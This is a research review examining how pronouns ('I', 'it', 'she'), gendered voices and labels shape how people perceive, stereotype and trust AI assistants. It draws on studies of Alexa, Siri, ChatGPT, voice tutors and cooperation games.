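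Reani and colleagues, by contrast, detected no effect on trust when their financial adviser wrote in a friendly style. The studies' designs may partly explain the difference. Kadambi's participants had an average of about 18 interactions each and could compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, whereas each of Reani's participants met a single adviser. Comparison makes small differences easier to detect, but it also makes them more obvious than they would be to someone who uses one assistant every day. The topic may also matter, since people may want more warmth from a chatbot that discusses their relationships than from one that discusses their savings.

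All of these results are ratings. *Believing Anthropomorphism* comes closest to measuring reliance, with a rating of whether people would check a reply elsewhere. Neither "I" nor the voice changed that rating overall, even though the voice made replies seem more accurate. As far as the researchers knew, all the replies were correct, so people were not wrong to believe them.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. To find out whether "I" causes overtrust, researchers would have to vary the pronoun throughout a conversation, keep the warmth and confidence of the wording the same, and count how often people accept wrong answers.

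### Ten ways to say "I" in Japanese

The English word "I" reveals nothing about the speaker's gender or age. Japanese has many words for "I", and most suggest something about the speaker. Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024) tested ten of them with ChatGPT in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*. Based on earlier research on Japanese, they expected each word to suggest a particular kind of speaker.

| Pronoun | Expected impression |
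|---|---|
| *watashi*, written 私 | Gender-neutral; the usual choice in public |
| *watashi*, written わたし | Feminine |
| *atashi* | More feminine |
| *boku* | Masculine |
| *ore* | More masculine |
| *watakushi* | Gender-neutral, formal, urban, not young |
| *atakushi* | Feminine, formal, urban, not young |
| *uchi* | Feminine, casual |
| *jibun* | Masculine, formal, urban |
| *washi* | Masculine, older, rural, casual |

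The first two rows are the same spoken word in different scripts, so a text chatbot can make a distinction that a voice assistant cannot.

Fujii and colleagues showed silent videos of ChatGPT conversations to 201 people from two regions of Japan, Kanto in the east and Kinki in the west. The conversations covered topics such as Mount Fuji and whether ChatGPT liked sushi. They found that the first-person pronoun alone could change the gender, age, region and formality that people perceived in ChatGPT, though not every prediction held. They concluded that conveying regional differences may take more than a pronoun.

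Every participant watched all ten versions, which probably made the pronouns more noticeable than in normal use. The study was also about who ChatGPT seemed to be, so it does not show whether people would trust a chatbot more if it called itself *ore* rather than *atashi*.

The American results may not apply to Japan. The American experiment compared "I" with "the system". A Japanese version would have to choose among several words for "I", most of which also suggest gender, age or formality. If the result differed from the American one, the researchers could not tell whether people were responding to the first person or to the kind of person the word suggested.

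The alternatives to "I" also differ between languages. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so an assistant can avoid the pronoun without the stiffness of "the system". Fujii and colleagues note that the neutral pronoun 私 can seem evasive in some social settings, so it is not always a safe default for a Japanese assistant. In Spanish, the verb ending shows who is speaking, so *no puedo* means "I can't" without any pronoun. Banning only the Spanish word for "I" would therefore not stop an assistant from speaking in the first person.

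## What do "it", "she" and "he" show about how users see an assistant?

An assistant's use of "I" depends mainly on its developer, but users choose whether to call it "it", "she" or "he". Their choice seems to depend more on whether the product has a woman's name than on whether they see it as something like a person. Researchers often take "she" as a sign that the user sees something like a person and "it" as a sign that they see a machine, but the evidence gives this little support. In a comparison of three voice assistants, people said "she" most often about the one whose answers were the least human-like.

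### Counting pronouns in reviews and forums

*Alexa, Google, Siri* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2021) examines which pronouns people use for each assistant. The researchers collected 39,123 reviews and forum posts in English and used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the assistants. For example, in "I gave Alexa to my mother and she loves it", the program has to link "she" to the mother rather than to Alexa. The researchers classed "he", "she" and the singular "they" as personal pronouns, and "it" as a pronoun for objects.

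| Assistant | Where people wrote | "She" | "He" | "They" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon reviews | 70% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| Alexa | Google Play reviews | 77% | 0% | 3% | 20% |
| Alexa | Reddit | 75% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Google Assistant | Google Play reviews | 37% | 6% | 3% | 55% |
| Google Assistant | Reddit | 11% | 4% | 5% | 80% |
| Siri | Reddit | 81% | 6% | 3% | 11% |

These figures are shares of pronouns rather than people, so a fan who writes "she" ten times counts ten times as much as someone who writes "it" once. Abercrombie and colleagues nevertheless write that up to 76.5 per cent of "users" call Alexa "her".

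In an earlier study, "Alexa is my new BFF" (2017), Purington and colleagues sorted a small number of Alexa reviews by hand. Abercrombie and colleagues describe the result as a roughly even split between personal and object pronouns, whereas only 27 per cent of the pronouns in the newer Amazon reviews were "it". People may have changed how they talk about Alexa, but the method changed too. "It" is hard for a program to count because the word can refer to the smart speaker, the app or nothing at all, as in "it's raining".

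All three assistants spoke US English in a female voice by default at the time, but only Google Assistant lacked a woman's name. On Google Play, "she" made up 37 per cent of the pronouns used for Google Assistant, against 77 per cent for Alexa. The gap was wider on Reddit, at 11 per cent against 75. The name is a likely reason for the difference, but not the only possible one, since the two products also differed in what they could do and how strongly they reminded people of their makers.

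Abercrombie and colleagues conclude that people tend to see the systems as female "irrespective of their names and branding", which fits poorly with these gaps. They also say people used gendered pronouns for Google Assistant just under half the time, which was true on Google Play (43 per cent) but not on Reddit (15 per cent).

The count is weaker evidence of how an assistant's voice affects the pronoun people use. Some people had switched Siri or Google Assistant to a male voice, and "he" was rare for both assistants. But the researchers didn't know which voice each writer had chosen, so the figures don't show whether people with a male-voiced Siri usually said "he".

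There seems to be no comparable count for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the Alexa figures may be a poor guide to them. ChatGPT doesn't have a person's name, and 82 per cent of the 1,000 American adults Verasight surveyed in December 2025 said it has no gender (*Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender*).

Some recent research estimates which pronoun would fit a sentence instead of counting the ones people wrote. A measure called AnthroScore hides the name of the AI system and has a language model calculate how probable "he", "she" and "it" are in the gap:

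score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) ÷ P(it)]

If "he" and "she" have a combined probability of 0.06 and "it" has 0.03, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.7. A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better than "it". By this measure, the share of research abstracts with anthropomorphic wording rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024, according to *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025). *AI as We Describe It* (2025) applies the same measure to public discussion of language models in health.

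AnthroScore can detect human-sounding descriptions even when the writer uses no pronoun. But a scientist who writes that a model "decides" may choose the verb only because it is short, so a high score doesn't show what the scientist believes.

### Does "she" mean "a person"?

Abercrombie and colleagues also put 100 questions, such as "Do you have kids?", to each assistant and had two researchers judge the replies. They found signs of humanness in 47 per cent of Google Assistant's replies, 22 per cent of Alexa's and 12 per cent of Siri's. Yet Siri attracted the most personal pronouns and Google Assistant the fewest, which suggests that people don't choose pronouns by how human an assistant acts.

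Greater use of "she" did not go with warmer language either. Siri had the highest share of "she", but Reddit posts about it scored only 42 on a scale of emotional tone, where a higher score means more positive language. Posts about Google Assistant scored 55 and posts about Alexa 60. Three products are too few to establish a pattern, and people who post on a Siri forum may mostly want help with a fault. Still, these results give reason to doubt that pronouns are a good gauge of how attached people are.

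For some users the pronoun clearly expresses a belief about the assistant, while for others it is a habit, and counting pronouns does not distinguish the two. One Amazon reviewer explained calling Alexa "her" because "she is more than just a device". In Tom's Guide's *Is AI male or female?* (2026), the journalist Amanda Caswell describes calling Siri "she" and noticing only afterwards.

In *Is Alexa female, male, or neutral?*, Fortunati and de Luca (2022) asked 322 people in the United States and 333 in Italy about Alexa's gender and compared their answers with the pronouns they used when writing about it. Eighty per cent identified Alexa as female, but the gender people gave Alexa did not match their pronouns. If pronouns are an unreliable guide even to the gender someone sees in Alexa, they are probably a worse guide to whether someone sees it as a person.

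Many people may see an assistant as its own kind of being, neither a person nor an ordinary object. In a related study, *Do people perceive Alexa as gendered?* (2022), Fortunati, Edwards and colleagues found that American and Italian participants associated Alexa with a separate category, a "virtual assistant" or "digital helper". English has no pronoun for that category, so neither "she" nor "it" fits well.

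English speakers also use "she" for plenty of things they don't mistake for people. Sailors call a ship "she" without thinking it has feelings, and dog owners call a dog "she" because they know its sex. A child may call a teddy bear "he" as part of a game. Adults probably wrote most of the reviews, so we can learn little from the counts about what children mean by the pronouns they use for Alexa.

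### Languages that force a choice

Pronouns are even weaker evidence of what users believe in languages where every noun has a gender. Mecit, Lowrey and Shrum (2022) point out in *Grammatical gender and anthropomorphism* that English marks gender only for humans, whereas French marks it for objects too. A French speaker may refer to the same chatbot as *il* (he) after calling it *un assistant* and as *elle* (she) after calling it *une intelligence artificielle*. The pronoun matches the gender of the noun, so it doesn't show that the speaker sees the chatbot as a person.

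Grammar could still affect how people think. Mecit and colleagues propose that a language without a separate word for "it" changes how its speakers picture objects, and so how readily they anthropomorphise them. Research on everyday objects gives mixed support to the broader idea that grammatical gender affects thought. Chen and Faitaki asked 140 adults to choose how masculine or feminine a voice should be for each of 32 objects, and French speakers' choices tended to follow French grammar. But people have little else to go on when answering such an odd question, so they may use grammar as a hint.

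*The Influence of Grammatical Gender on Object Conceptualization Is Weak and Language-Dependent* used a less direct test and found a weaker effect, which varied by language. One group of people listed adjectives for objects, and a second group rated how masculine or feminine the adjectives were. The first group never had to assign a gender to anything, so they had less reason to rely on grammatical gender.

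In German, *Roboter* (robot) is masculine, so the usual pronoun for one is *er* (he). Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023), in *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, tested whether this makes German speakers see robots as more male than English speakers do. They showed pictures of 15 robots to 41 people from each group, who rated each one from 0 (male) to 100 (female). The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, though people rated robots with more human-like bodies as more male.

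That is only weak evidence that language makes no difference. A simple comparison of two groups of 41 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and will miss most smaller ones. The researchers also called each machine a "robotic system", a neuter term in German, so participants may not have been thinking of the masculine word.

In some languages, an assistant has to use gendered words for itself. Urdu verbs can show the speaker's gender, so "I will do" is *karungi* for a woman and *karunga* for a man. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered questions about menstrual health in Urdu written with Latin letters. Its designers had given it no gender, but it used *karungi*. Some users still described it as a "machine", a "robot" or "AI".

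### Which way does the influence run?

If people who call an assistant "she" like it more, the pronoun may have made them fonder of it, or their fondness may have led them to say "she". Something else could also have caused both, as in this invented example.

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 owners of a smart speaker called Nora. The device recognizes the speech of half of them well and the other half badly, perhaps because of their accents. Owners whose speech it recognizes well are happier with it and also find it natural to say "she". Within each half, owners are equally satisfied whichever pronoun they use.

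| | Say "she" | Say "it" | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora understands them well | 400 | 100 | 8 |
| Nora understands them badly | 100 | 400 | 5 |

The people who say "she" have an average satisfaction of 7.4:

(400 × 8 + 100 × 5) ÷ 500 = 7.4

The people who say "it" average 5.6:

(100 × 8 + 400 × 5) ÷ 500 = 5.6

If the company responded to this gap of 1.8 points by getting everyone to say "she", the average for all 1,000 owners would stay at 6.5, because Nora would still misunderstand half of them. The company could spot the mistake by comparing owners within each half, but only if it had measured how well Nora understood them.

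An experiment avoids the problem by assigning the pronoun. Roesler and colleagues came closest to this in their second experiment, where they described robots with grammatically feminine, masculine or neuter wording. Masculine wording tended to make people see gender-neutral robots as male. So wording can change the gender people see in a machine, at least in a language with grammatical gender.

This result doesn't show that "he" or "she" makes a machine seem more human, let alone more trustworthy, and it might not carry over to English. German grammar requires *er* for a robot, but calling a robot "he" in English breaks the usual rule, so listeners may read more into it.

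No published experiment seems to have given English speakers two descriptions of an AI assistant that differed only in using "it" or "she". Waytz and colleagues referred to their self-driving car Iris as female, but they also gave it a name and a voice. An experiment that changed only the pronoun would be cheap to run, and it could test how pronouns affect people who hear them, such as a child whose parents always call Alexa "she". Counting the pronouns that users choose can't measure that effect.

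### Choosing "it" on purpose

News organisations have set pronoun rules without such evidence. In August 2022 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many journalists follow, told writers not to use "she" for "nations, ships, storms or voice assistants except in direct quotations". Hughes (2022) quotes the rule in *New Genderless AP Style Rules*, a blog post that ridicules it.

The agency's later guidance on AI gives a different kind of reason. Meir's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, presents it as a way to help journalists explain the technology accurately. The guidance advises them to avoid gendered pronouns and "language that attributes human characteristics to these systems", and to remember that people with their own biases and aims build AI systems. The 2026 stylebook additions listed in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush,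 2026) concern AI agents, "AI slop" and "vibe coding", not pronouns.

The two reasons differ in strength. No reader will think a ship is a woman because a reporter calls it "she", so the case for calling a ship "it" is about how people talk about women. Calling an assistant that converses "she" might mislead some readers. Nobody has shown that this happens, but writing "it" takes a journalist almost no effort.

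Makers' rules have been less consistent. In 2021, Abercrombie and colleagues found that Apple told developers not to use gendered pronouns for Siri, and Google advised them not to give its Assistant a gender. Amazon denied in its guidelines that Alexa had a gender identity but also wrote that "Alexa isn't a person, but she has a persona". Apple's rule applied only to developers, and customers went on calling Siri "she".

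Anthropic calls Claude "it" for a different reason. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they use the word in "a special sense" because they regard Claude as a new kind of entity that existing terms often fit badly. They write that the pronoun is "not an implicit claim about Claude's nature". They don't mean to suggest that Claude is a mere object, and they leave open whether it might be a subject as well. They allow that "it" may be the wrong choice and that Claude may come to prefer another pronoun, and they say they are "not wedded" to using it in the future.

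AP and Anthropic therefore use "it" for nearly opposite reasons: AP to avoid suggesting that software has human qualities, and Anthropic to avoid settling what Claude is. Most people who see "it" in a news story or on a product page won't know either reason and will probably take the word in its ordinary sense. Anthropic's sense may matter more for Claude, since Askell and colleagues wrote the document mainly for Claude to read and Anthropic uses it in training.

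*What are your chatbot's pronouns?*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, argues that "we need a new pronoun" for chatbots, which could avoid the choice between "it" and "she". The column is mostly about the problem with "I" and "you" in conversation. Its author told Google's Bard chatbot that it was hallucinating, got an apology, and realised that both of them had been using words that imply a mind. The column points out that changing "you're hallucinating" to "it is hallucinating" is confusing when addressing the chatbot itself. The columnist expects a new pronoun to be distracting at first, but sees that as an advantage because it would keep reminding people that they were talking to a machine.

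The reminder might not last, because people could get used to the new pronoun and say it as automatically as Caswell said "she". The new pronoun would also be harder to introduce in some languages than in English. French adjectives agree in gender with the noun or pronoun they describe, so a French speaker with a new pronoun for chatbots would still have to choose between "intelligent" and "intelligente".

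## What does a male or female voice or label change?

An assistant's maker chooses the voice users first hear, and for years that was usually a woman's. Experiments give fairly good evidence that people apply gender stereotypes to assistants, but little evidence that they generally trust one gender's voice more than the other's. A listener may, for example, find a female voice kinder than a male one and still trust both equally. The evidence on whether people trust a voice of their own gender more is mixed.

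### Why most early assistants sounded female

About 70 per cent of voice assistants offered only a female voice in 2019, according to an estimate cited in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022). Companies that gave a reason said customers preferred female voices. Microsoft told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that it wanted its assistant, Cortana, to be helpful, supportive and trustworthy, and that "a female voice was the stronger choice". *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (Blakemore, 2024) quotes this remark and adds that other companies have been vaguer.

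Carmakers had already faced the same choice. *User Perceptions and Stereotypic Responses to Gender and Age of Voice Assistants* (Watkins, 2021) describes how one polled people before picking the voice for its first built-in navigation system and found that they rated female voices more favourably. But German drivers of BMW's 5 Series complained about "taking directions from a woman", according to UXmatters' *The Sound of Silence* (2018). The same article reports that Siri had a male voice by default on Arabic, Dutch, French and British iPhones, so Apple evidently didn't think everyone preferred a woman's voice. People who do prefer a woman's voice don't necessarily trust what it says more.

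UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had another explanation, which UN News' *Are robots sexist?* summarises as a shortage of women on the technical teams that build assistants. The shortage might explain why nobody stopped an assistant from flirting with users who insulted it, but not why Apple gave American users a female voice and British users a male one.

### What UNESCO objected to

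UNESCO made this argument in *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 report on women and digital skills. EQUALS's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a page by one of UNESCO's partners, traces the title to Siri's reply when a user called it a bitch. According to Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices*, the report objected that female-voiced assistants spread gender bias, make sexual harassment and verbal abuse seem acceptable, and send messages about how women and girls should respond to requests. UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore "genderless" voices, according to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*.

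These objections concern an assistant's job and replies as well as its voice. UNESCO worried that giving a woman's voice to an assistant that sets reminders and plays music on command presents women as docile helpers. A company can change the replies without changing the voice. By April 2019, Apple had replaced Siri's answer to the insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", but EQUALS considered the new reply just as submissive.

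Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director of gender equality, said that the assistants' subservience "influences how people speak to female voices". To test whether it also changes how people treat women, researchers would have to measure how people behave towards real women after using a female-voiced or male-voiced assistant. None of the experiments described below did this. Someone can still object to a product that portrays women as servants, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour.

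Users now have more choice of voice. Blakemore reported in July 2024 that most assistants offered both male- and female-sounding voices and that many companies had removed the labels "male" and "female" from their menus. Alexa had one male and one female voice for each accent, according to *Building Trust Through Voice* (2024). Defaults have changed less. The University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) still described Siri and Alexa as defaulting to female voices. This isn't fully accurate for Siri, since Apple announced in 2021 that people setting it up in English would choose a voice themselves.

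### Computer tutors with male and female voices

The classic evidence of stereotyping comes from Nass, Moon and Green (1997), who had 40 people use computers whose only hint of gender was a recorded voice. They tested for three stereotypes and found all three. In the best-known test, a computer with a male or female voice taught people about either technology or love and relationships. According to Watkins, people rated the female-voiced computer as the better teacher on relationships and the male-voiced one as better on technology. Afterwards, all the participants denied that the voices had made any difference.

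The effect was very large. Based on the test statistic that Watkins gives, the match between voice and topic accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation not explained by other factors in the analysis. An effect this large in a small sample is a reason for caution, especially since a much larger repeat of the same laboratory's politeness experiment found no effect.

Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, updated the tutoring experiment with 85 students in California. An app called TutorBot read each student ten facts on each of two topics, using a synthetic female voice for one topic and a synthetic male voice for the other. The facts included how a keyboard works and how eye contact affects empathy. The students then took a memory test and rated the app's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability. The voice's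 gender had no significant effect on memory or on any rating, whatever the topic.

The result does not rule out a moderate amount of stereotyping. On helpfulness, the female voice scored an estimated 0.16 standard deviations higher than the male voice on relationships and about 0.44 lower on computers. This difference between topics (*p* = .08) matches the pattern Nass and colleagues found. The pattern almost disappears on knowledge, the rating closest to the original stereotype. Each student heard only one voice per topic, so the researchers had to compare different students to test for this pattern, and 85 students is a small sample for that.

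Accent made a clearer difference than gender. The students rated voices with a Spanish accent roughly half a standard deviation lower than American ones on competence, knowledge and helpfulness, though they remembered the facts about equally well. So people still judged a machine by a social category in its voice, in this case where the speaker seemed to come from.

In other experiments, people judged a voice's personality by gender stereotypes. *Female by Default?* (Tolmeijer, Zierau and colleagues, 2021) tested 234 people's reactions to assistants whose voices differed in gender and pitch. According to Blakemore, people were more likely to call female-sounding voices "delicate" and "empathetic" and male-sounding ones "dominant". Jones and Zellou also cite a 2020 experiment in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likable but less competent than a male-voiced one. The evidence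 for stereotypes about warmth and dominance is therefore better than the evidence that people still expect more computer knowledge from a male voice.

### Playing a game with a "female" bot

These experiments all collected opinions or memory scores. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) measured choices instead. Its 402 participants, all in the United Kingdom, played the Prisoner's Dilemma for points that became a cash bonus. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo") without knowing the other's choice. The study was published in *iScience* in December 2025 (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025).

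| | Partner goes team | Partner goes solo |
|---|---|---|
| **You go team** | You 70, partner 70 | You 0, partner 100 |
| **You go solo** | You 100, partner 0 | You 30, partner 30 |

A player earns 30 points more by going solo, whatever the partner does. But if both go solo, each gets 30 points instead of the 70 they could have had.

After two practice rounds, each participant played once against each of eight partners. A label and an icon presented each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. No partner had a voice, and a computer chose all the partners' moves at random. The participants cooperated at these rates:

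| Partner's label | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

People cooperated with the "female" bot 14.7 percentage points more often than with the "male" one. With about 400 choices for each label, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points. Women cooperated with the female bot 61 per cent of the time and with the male bot 44 per cent of the time. Men also cooperated more often with the female bot, 48 per cent of the time compared with 36 per cent for the male bot.

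Someone may go solo out of greed or fear, so Bazazi and colleagues also asked participants to predict each partner's move. Players who go solo despite expecting cooperation are exploiting the partner. Those who go solo when they expect the partner to do the same are harder to interpret, because some are acting out of distrust while others are selfish and would have gone solo anyway.

Among people who went solo against a female-labelled partner, 48.6 per cent were exploiting her or it, compared with 18.4 per cent for male-labelled partners. Bazazi and colleagues conclude that gender biases from human life carry over to bots, including a tendency to exploit females. But these percentages leave out everyone who cooperated. Multiplying out the published figures, which combine human and AI partners, gives a fuller picture:

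| Partner's label | Cooperated | Exploited the partner | Went solo, expecting the same | Expected cooperation | Exploiters among those expecting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 20.1% | 21.3% | 73% | 28% |
| Male | 39.7% | 11.1% | 49.2% | 40% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 22.4% | 27.6% | 66% | 34% |
| No gender | 48.6% | 18.9% | 32.5% | 61% | 31% |

When people expected cooperation, they exploited female-labelled and male-labelled partners at the same rate, 28 per cent. They exploited female-labelled partners more often overall because they expected many more of them to cooperate. The female label seems to have made partners look more cooperative without making people greedier.

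Exploitation accounted for 40.6 per cent of decisions to go solo against AI partners and 29.5 per cent against humans, and it was most common against female bots. Distrust was most common towards male humans, and people cooperated with male bots and male humans at almost the same rate. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that people distrusted male bots more than male humans.

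The participants' expectations resemble what people already believe about men and women. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, people guessed that female players of a Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate 63.9 per cent of the time and male players 44.2 per cent. The real difference may be much smaller, since in the British experiment women cooperated with human partners 53.9 per cent of the time and men 49.2 per cent.

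However, labeling a product "female" may not have the same effect. The researchers told participants that the bots had learned by watching humans play and then had to identify with a gender "based on their experience with the game". Participants could reasonably infer that a bot calling itself female played the way women do, so the label gave them information about its likely move. The gender of Siri's voice does not provide such information. Participants also encountered all eight labels in quick succession, which drew attention to gender.

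Bazazi and colleagues also suggest that giving a bot a gender can make people more willing to cooperate with it. Their participants cooperated with humans and AI about equally (52 and 49 per cent), whereas earlier studies found a clear preference for humans over genderless bots. But participants also treated the genderless bot almost exactly like its human counterpart, so the gender label can't be the whole explanation. Nationality may matter more. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, which was not about gendered bots, Americans cooperated with 49 per cent of humans and 36 per cent of AI agents, while people in Japan cooperated with both about equally (41 and 42 per cent).

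### Do people trust one gender's voice more?

People in the game were more likely to rely on a partner to cooperate if it was labelled female than if it was labelled male. They were judging the partner's goodwill, but someone who asks an assistant for medical advice also has to judge its competence. Two studies involving the same researcher had conflicting results on which voice people trust for such advice.

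Blakemore reports that in a study co-authored by Christopher Mayhorn, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, people trusted a female voice more for advice on medication and saw female voices as more benevolent. Goodman (2024) got a different result in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, a dissertation Mayhorn supervised. Goodman had 77 adults under 31 and 73 aged 65 or over ask four assistants what to do about medical symptoms. The assistants gave equivalent guidance, but one sounded like a younger man, one like a younger woman, one like an older man and one like an older woman.

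This time people trusted the younger man's voice more than either the younger woman's or the older man's, so they didn't simply prefer men. Goodman found that the voice had only a small effect on trust and on how likely people said they were to follow the advice, with no consistent bias by gender or age.

Watkins played health advice to 112 younger and older adults in similar voices and found no overall difference in trust. The screen also showed the assistant's supposed past accuracy, either 95 or 45 per cent. At 45 per cent, people trusted the younger woman's voice more than the other three, though Watkins had predicted the reverse. *Beyond the Machine* (2026), a review, mentions research in which people forgave a female assistant's errors more readily than a male one's.

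If that holds up, a female voice could add to overtrust in an unreliable assistant. But the evidence is still thin. Watkins planned the sample to detect large effects, and the result appeared only when the analysis combined gender, age and reliability. Every answer people heard was also correct, so the study didn't test whether they would forgive an actual mistake.

The largest experiment tested persuasion, which is related to trust but not the same. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their minds on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions, and the researchers randomly gave each a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Overall, neither voice persuaded people more. With about 2,150 people per group, a simple comparison would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, so any general advantage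 is probably tiny.

The female voice did less well when it argued for positions that conflict with stereotypes about women, while the male voice had no such disadvantage. A voice's gender can therefore have effects that depend on what the assistant is saying, even when the average effect is zero. A company that tests two voices only on weather reports might miss a difference that matters when the assistant gives firm advice.

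Stereotypes don't reliably predict which voice people will prefer for a given job. Money is a stereotypically male subject, but in *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?*, men and women both rated a finance coach most favourably when it had a female voice. Men preferred the female coach when it was less assertive and independent, while women tended to prefer it when it was more so.

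Tolmeijer and colleagues also found no significant difference in trust between the gendered voices and a gender-ambiguous one, designed to sound neither clearly male nor clearly female. With 234 people and five voices, they could have missed a small difference. Participants did apply stereotypes to the voices, but this did not lead to any obvious gap in trust.

These results conflict with the simple business case for female voices. Microsoft may have been right that its customers liked them, but there is no good evidence that people trust an assistant more when it has a woman's voice than when it has a man's.

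### Do people trust a voice like their own?

No one voice may suit everyone, because people may trust a voice more when it resembles their own. This follows from what psychologists call similarity-attraction, the idea that people tend to like and trust others who are like them. *Match or Mismatch?* (Reinkemeier and Gnewuch, 2022) tested it with 380 people, who listened to a recording of a customer buying a book through a voice assistant and imagined being that customer. The assistant spoke in one of two synthetic German voices, Hans or Vicki. Each voice had an introverted version and an extraverted version, which was faster, louder and higher-pitched.

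| Type of trust (7-point scale) | Gender differs | Gender matches | Personality differs | Personality matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 4.65 | 4.75 | 4.38 | 5.02 |
| Competence | 5.22 | 5.40 | 5.04 | 5.56 |
| Benevolence | 4.78 | 4.95 | 4.56 | 5.16 |

A match in gender made no significant difference. With this sample size, the margin of error is about ±0.3 points, so there could be no effect or a small one. The test may also have been weak, because the customer in the recording might have sounded nothing like the listener.

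Reinkemeier and Gnewuch also reported that a gender match increased trust in the benevolence of the female assistant, Vicki, but not of the male one, Hans. A simpler explanation is that women saw more goodwill in both assistants than men did, regardless of matching. Women rated Vicki higher than men did, and they also rated Hans somewhat higher, though the difference for Hans was not significant.

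The personality result looks much stronger, but it doesn't show that matching caused the trust. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch randomly assigned the voice, then calculated the match by comparing people's ratings of themselves and the assistant on words such as "cheerful" and "enthusiastic". Someone who saw themselves as cheerful and liked the assistant might call it cheerful too, and so count as a match. Other research on personality matching is mixed. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which drivers liked and trusted an assistant more when its personality matched theirs, and another in which matching a virtual human's extraversion to the user's did not help a mental health programme.

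Goodman also found that sharing a gender or age group with the assistant did not significantly predict trust, but feeling similar to it did, for all four voices. People may feel similar to a voice because they already trust it, so designers can't tell from this correlation which feature to change.

The best evidence for matching a voice's gender to the user's comes from self-driving cars. *Artificial intelligence voice gender, gender role congruity, and trust in automated vehicles* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2025) found that people's cognitive and affective trust in a car rose when its voice matched their own gender and fitted the gender role they expected. Matching helped less when the voice did not fit that role. The same team had set out the two theories behind this test, similarity and gender roles, before seeing the results, in a research plan called *Finding the Right Voice*.

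In the study, as the University of Michigan describes it, more than 300 American drivers watched six short videos of a car driving itself while its voice explained its actions, and they rated their trust after each one. A voice that matched the driver's gender but not the expected role mainly raised affective trust, the emotional side of trust. Similarity in age also affected this emotional side more than confidence in the car. The university's account appears to draw on two papers by the same team, which may share the same drivers, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

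The car study and the bookshop study differ in ways that could explain their results. American drivers watched a machine do something dangerous, while German-language listeners heard someone buy a book. A match might matter more when there is something to fear. But the drivers only rated a video, and their ratings don't show whether they would let the machine steer.

People may also respond to how much a voice sounds like their own, which can have little to do with gender. In online experiments by researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Germany, people rated an AI voice as more trustworthy and likeable when it resembled theirs, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to trust an AI voice that sounds like us*. A voice designed to sound average had no such advantage. Two women can have very different voices, so a woman could trust a voice like her own without trusting women's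 voices in general.

Accent could make a voice sound familiar, and the American students in Jones and Zellou's study preferred American voices to Spanish-accented ones. The students may have preferred the American voices because they sounded like their own, or because of a prejudice against foreign accents. Playing the same voices to students from Spain would help separate the two explanations. If similarity explains the preference, those students should prefer the Spanish accent.

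## Can an assistant be made to seem genderless?

Apple offers a gender-neutral voice for Siri called Quinn, but most listeners hear some gender even in voices designed to be ambiguous. Text assistants come closer to seeming genderless. Most people say ChatGPT has no gender, although they lean towards "male" when they have to choose. An ambiguous voice may weaken some stereotypes, but it doesn't reliably make an assistant seem less human.

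### Pitch, resonance and intonation

The most obvious difference between men's and women's voices is pitch. Mooshammer and Etzrodt put the average at 100 to 120 hertz (vibrations per second) for men and 200 to 220 for women, with an ambiguous range of about 145 to 165. Men's and women's voices also differ in resonance. The throat and mouth strengthen certain frequencies, called formants, which are roughly 15 to 20 per cent higher in women for the same vowel because women's vocal tracts are shorter on average. To change the gender people hear, a designer usually has to shift both pitch and formants.

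Sound engineers measure changes in pitch in semitones, the step between neighbouring keys on a piano. Raising a voice by *n* semitones gives:

new pitch = old pitch × 2^(*n*/12)

Moving a typical man's voice from 110 hertz to the middle of the ambiguous range, at 155, takes about six semitones.

Intonation, the rise and fall of pitch across a sentence, can also suggest a gender. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) tested male and female voices from the company ElevenLabs in styles such as "flirty". Listeners' impressions still differed when every voice spoke the same words, which suggests that delivery was partly responsible. To keep delivery constant, Mooshammer and Etzrodt made a male, a female and an ambiguous voice from one synthetic voice, changing only its pitch and formants.

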